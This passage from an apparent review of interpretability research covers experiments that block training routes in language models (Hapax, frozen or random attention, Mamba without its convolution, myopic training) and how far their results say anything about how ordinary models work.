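The answer-excluded test probably favors Hapax, though. Because the loss skips every case where copying a pair would be right, copying is always wrong on the tokens that remain. Hapax therefore trains the model to avoid copying, and six of the ten heads that attended most to the token to be copied lowered that token's score. Avoiding copying helps on this test because the examples contain only wrong answers. On sentiment, excluding the answer lowered the ordinary model's accuracy from 64.6 to 2.7 percent and raised the Hapax model's from 17.4 to 36.8 percent. The translation and word tasks make a fairer comparison, since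 their scores hardly change between the two tests, and Hapax did better on both.

Hapax also leaves about a third of the copying ability in place. A stricter version also skipped near matches, such as the same word with and without a leading space. It cut copying accuracy by 89 percent, but average accuracy on the 34 tasks fell to 10.9 percent, or 12.8 percent with the answer excluded. Perhaps the remaining copying had been supporting the other tasks. The model may also have had too little to learn from, since this version skipped 52.5 percent of all tokens, and the researchers ran no random control to rule that out.

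### Penalising the usual copying pattern

Before settling on Hapax, Şahin and colleagues tried to prevent induction heads directly. They added a penalty to the loss whenever a head attended to the token just after an earlier match. This attention pattern weakened, but the model still learned to repeat random sequences. Its heads had begun to attend one position away, where the same information was available.

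In another attempt, they reset the weights of any head that began to act as an induction head. A model with 160 million parameters then formed three times as many of these heads as it normally would. Copying still helped the model predict the training text, so training kept producing ways to do it. Someone who checked only the penalised model's attention pattern might have wrongly concluded that it could no longer copy.

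### Freezing or randomising attention

In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) froze parts of the network at their random starting values and trained the rest. Their Frozen-QK model freezes the query and key matrices in every head. Their MixiT model replaces the attention weights with fixed random numbers that do not depend on the text.

These restrictions differ more than they seem to. In Frozen-QK, the attention score is still

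$$s_{ij} = \frac{(x_i W_Q) \cdot (x_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

and only $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are random. The vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$ come from parts that do train, so the model can learn to write vectors that the random matrices happen to match in a useful way. In MixiT, nothing the model learns can change where a head attends.

| Task | Fully trained | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval from up to 30 pairs | 100% | 97.0% | 11.2% |
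| Several induction steps in a row | 99.99% | 96.7% | 48.6% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Checking whether brackets balance | 95.8% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Sentiment of reviews | 90.6% | 90.9% | 92.6% |
| Loss on Wikipedia | 2.78 nats | 3.07 nats | 3.73 nats |
| Loss on educational web pages | 3.05 nats | 3.16 nats | 4.08 nats |

Frozen-QK solved the retrieval task by forming an induction head, so training can build one without adjusting the query and key weights. Frozen-QK still learned attention patterns, so its success doesn't show that a model can do without them. MixiT, which couldn't learn them, failed at retrieval. On web pages, MixiT gave the correct next token, on average (geometric mean), little more than a third of the probability that the fully trained model did.

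MixiT did learn addition, bracket balancing and sentiment. The sentiment result makes sense because the words in a review usually reveal the writer's opinion however they are connected. Dong and colleagues suggest using MixiT to test whether a task requires in-context reasoning. MixiT can show that a task is learnable without in-context reasoning, but a fully trained model may still use learned attention for it, much as Gibson and colleagues' model used an MLP for induction.

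In a separate test of memorisation, the models had to learn 262,144 random pairs, each linking a key to one of 512 values. A value takes $\log_2 512 = 9$ bits, so the amount stored per trainable parameter is

$$\frac{9 \times 262{,}144 \times \text{accuracy}}{\text{trainable parameters}}$$

Here Dong and colleagues also tested a model with frozen MLPs.

| Model | Accuracy | Trainable parameters | Bits per parameter |
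|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 100% | 790,400 | 2.98 |
| Frozen-QK | 69% | 724,352 | 2.25 |
| MixiT | 67% | 724,736 | 2.18 |
| Frozen MLPs | 19% | 394,880 | 1.13 |

Freezing the MLPs did the most harm, even allowing for the smaller number of trainable parameters, which supports the claim that MLPs store most of the associations. But freezing the query and key weights, only 8 percent of the parameters, kept the model from learning nearly a third of the pairs. Dong and colleagues conclude that attention and MLPs store associations together. Trained attention could contribute more than the table suggests, because the fully trained model learned every pair and might have been able to learn more.

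### Mamba without its short convolution

The short convolution in a Mamba layer blends each token with the three before it. In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small Mamba models without this convolution on two retrieval tasks.

In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1", then sees "C" and has to answer "3". In the second task, associative treecall, a tree-shaped grammar generates the sequences, so the two members of a pair can be several tokens apart, like the related words "John" and "chicken" in "John decided to have chicken".

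Without the convolution, Mamba failed at associative recall. A convolution that read only the current token didn't help, but performance rose sharply once it could also read the previous token. On treecall, however, the largest Mamba without a convolution scored 93.4 percent, somewhat worse than an ordinary Mamba but better than two other designs trained normally.

To find out how the models did this, Arora and colleagues changed the key in the prompt, which made the right answer less likely. They then restored the original activations at one position between the first and second layers. In a transformer, restoring the activations at the value's position makes the right answer likely again. This is expected from two-layer induction, which stores the key at that position.

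In an ordinary Mamba that had learned associative recall, restoring the final query's position usually brought the answer back, which means the first layer had already looked it up. Within that layer, the convolution usually carried information about each key to the position of the next key. Restoring the value's position didn't help in this model, but it did bring the answer back in the Mamba models that had learned treecall without a convolution. Those models had learned two-layer induction, which ordinary Mamba models mostly didn't use on either task.

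So the restricted model's success on treecall is weak evidence of how an ordinary Mamba works. It's unclear why removing the convolution prevented learning on only one task. Arora and colleagues point to the varying distance between the members of a pair in treecall. But treecall also used 20 different tokens instead of 8,192, twice as many passes through the training data, and some pairs that were more common than others. Any of these differences might have made learning easier.

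### Blocking the signal from later predictions

Later positions in a transformer can read what it computes at earlier ones, so a computation at one position could help predict later tokens as well as the next one. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguished two ways this could happen. In pre-caching, the model computes something for use in a later prediction even though it doesn't help predict the next token. In the breadcrumbs account, the computations that help predict the next token also happen to be useful later.

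Training rewards pre-caching through only one part of the gradient. Write $\ell_j$ for the loss at position $j$, and $\theta_i$ for the model's weights as used at position $i$. Then

$$\nabla_\theta L = \sum_i \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_i + \sum_i \sum_{j > i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

The first sum improves each position's own prediction, and the second changes earlier computation to suit later predictions. Wu and colleagues removed the second sum, a method they call myopic training. Later positions can still read earlier ones, but their losses can't change what the earlier positions compute.

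They first tried this on a task where it helps to compute values in advance. Each position receives a random number $x$, and some answers require the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the ten previous numbers. The easiest approach is to compute each sine as its number arrives, although that position's own answer doesn't need it. When 30 percent of the answers required the sum, an ordinary two-layer transformer reached a loss of 0.003. The myopic transformer reached 1.03, not far below the 1.26 of a model that always outputs zero.

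The result was different on ordinary text. With the GPT-2 small architecture and 64-token stretches, the loss was 3.28 nats after normal training and 3.40 after myopic training. A model that received nothing from earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept 94 percent of the benefit of context. This supports the breadcrumbs account for small models.

In Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap grew with size, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that larger models do more pre-caching. But they fine-tuned these models from ordinary checkpoints instead of training them from scratch, so part of the gap may come from disrupting what the models had already learned.

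Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) later found a much larger gap in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. They trained tiny models on simple children's stories, using several random seeds, and the loss was 2.53 nats with normal training and 3.29 with myopic training. The gap may be larger partly because they seem to have blocked more of the gradient. Wu and colleagues let later losses train the matrices that turn an earlier vector into keys and values, while Rofin and colleagues describe stopping the gradient after those matrices. In that case, Rofin and colleagues' models would get no direct training in what to pass on to later positions.

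Despite the higher loss, linear probes could read parts of speech and grammatical relations from the myopic models about as well as from ordinary ones. But the myopic models failed at a task that required them to record which tokens followed an "A" and use this information only later. An induction head also requires the model to record preceding tokens, but in ordinary text the preceding token helps predict the next one, so myopic training still rewards recording it.

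Blocking the gradient doesn't remove every feature that is useful only later, because the same weights operate at every position. If a feature helps with the next token at some positions, the model will tend to compute it at others too. In two toy tasks, Rofin and colleagues also gave the early and late positions separate weights. Features with no immediate use were hardest to read from models with both the blocked gradient and separate weights.

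### What it costs to serve later tokens

Wu and colleagues also measured whether computing information for later tokens makes a model worse at predicting the next one. They trained a model that read the vectors for earlier tokens from a frozen ordinary model, so it could use all of its own computation to predict the next token. Its loss was 3.26 nats and the ordinary model's was 3.28, so computing for later tokens raised the loss by about 0.02 nats.

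Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, tested the same idea by inserting an extra position after each token to predict the next one, leaving the original position to store information for later use. Later positions could read these extra positions only while they were among the most recent 64, so any information needed from further back had to be stored at the original tokens. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, this lowered the loss from 2.458 to 2.390 nats.

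The extra positions nearly double the computation, so the researchers also trained a version in which the added position both makes the prediction and stores information for later. Its loss was 2.410, so most of the improvement came from the extra computation. Separating the two jobs accounts for about 0.020 nats. This gain was between 0.019 and 0.021 nats at all five model sizes, starting from 53 million parameters. The total improvement grew with model size, which Monea and colleagues consider a promising trend, but the growth came from the extra computation. The 0.02 nats is close to Wu and colleagues' estimate, though the experiments differ enough that this may be a coincidence.

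### Is the closed route to blame?

A restricted model is a different model, and it may do badly because it is harder to train, even if the closed route was unimportant. An earlier design shows how this can happen. It kept the whole network random and trained only the embeddings and the output layer. In Dong and colleagues' tests, it added numbers perfectly with two layers but scored only 23.5 percent with eight. They found that the vectors for different tokens became more alike as they added layers. MixiT scales its random weights to prevent this, and it scored 100 percent with 8 and 16 layers. (MixiT also trains its MLPs, so the scaling may not be the only reason.)

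Tuning each model separately makes such failures less likely. Dong and colleagues searched for the best settings on each task, and Arora and colleagues trained about 200 models per experiment with different sizes and learning rates. Matching budgets also helps, as it did in the attention-only comparisons. Here, Şahin and colleagues matched the number of skipped tokens, and Monea and colleagues matched the added computation.

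Repeating the training with other random seeds shows whether a difference could be due to chance. Şahin and colleagues used one seed for their main comparison, but two more seeds, run on different hardware, gave a similar pattern. A pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters also gave a similar pattern, with Hapax averaging 25.2 percent on the 34 tasks and the ordinary model averaging 23.0 percent. Monea and colleagues confirmed their result with three seeds at one of the smaller sizes.

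None of this shows how an ordinary model works, so experimenters also have to test one directly, as Arora and colleagues did with Mamba. Rofin and colleagues tested for pre-caching in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, an ordinary language model. They removed one feature at a time and compared the effect on the next prediction with the effect on later ones. Features that mainly affected later predictions contributed less than others to a linear readout of upcoming tokens. Rofin and colleagues consider this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. The result suggests that preparation isn't the main reason future tokens are readable, but the model may still prepare in ways that a linear readout doesn't detect.

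Maar et al., in *What's the Plan?*, intervened on ordinary models as they wrote rhyming verse. Adding a vector at the end of one line changed both the rhyme at the end of the next and the words leading up to it. This worked in models with as few as a billion parameters. The models evidently use information about the rhyme before they write the rhyming word. But the sound of a line's last word may be available at the end of that line anyway, so the result doesn't show that training rewarded the model for preparing it.

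How far ahead models prepare seems to vary. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu et al. (2026) probed models during written reasoning and found that they plan precisely only a short way ahead. *Internal Planning in Language Models* reports that the distance depends on the task. This may be another reason myopic training increased loss by 0.12 nats in one experiment and 0.76 in another.
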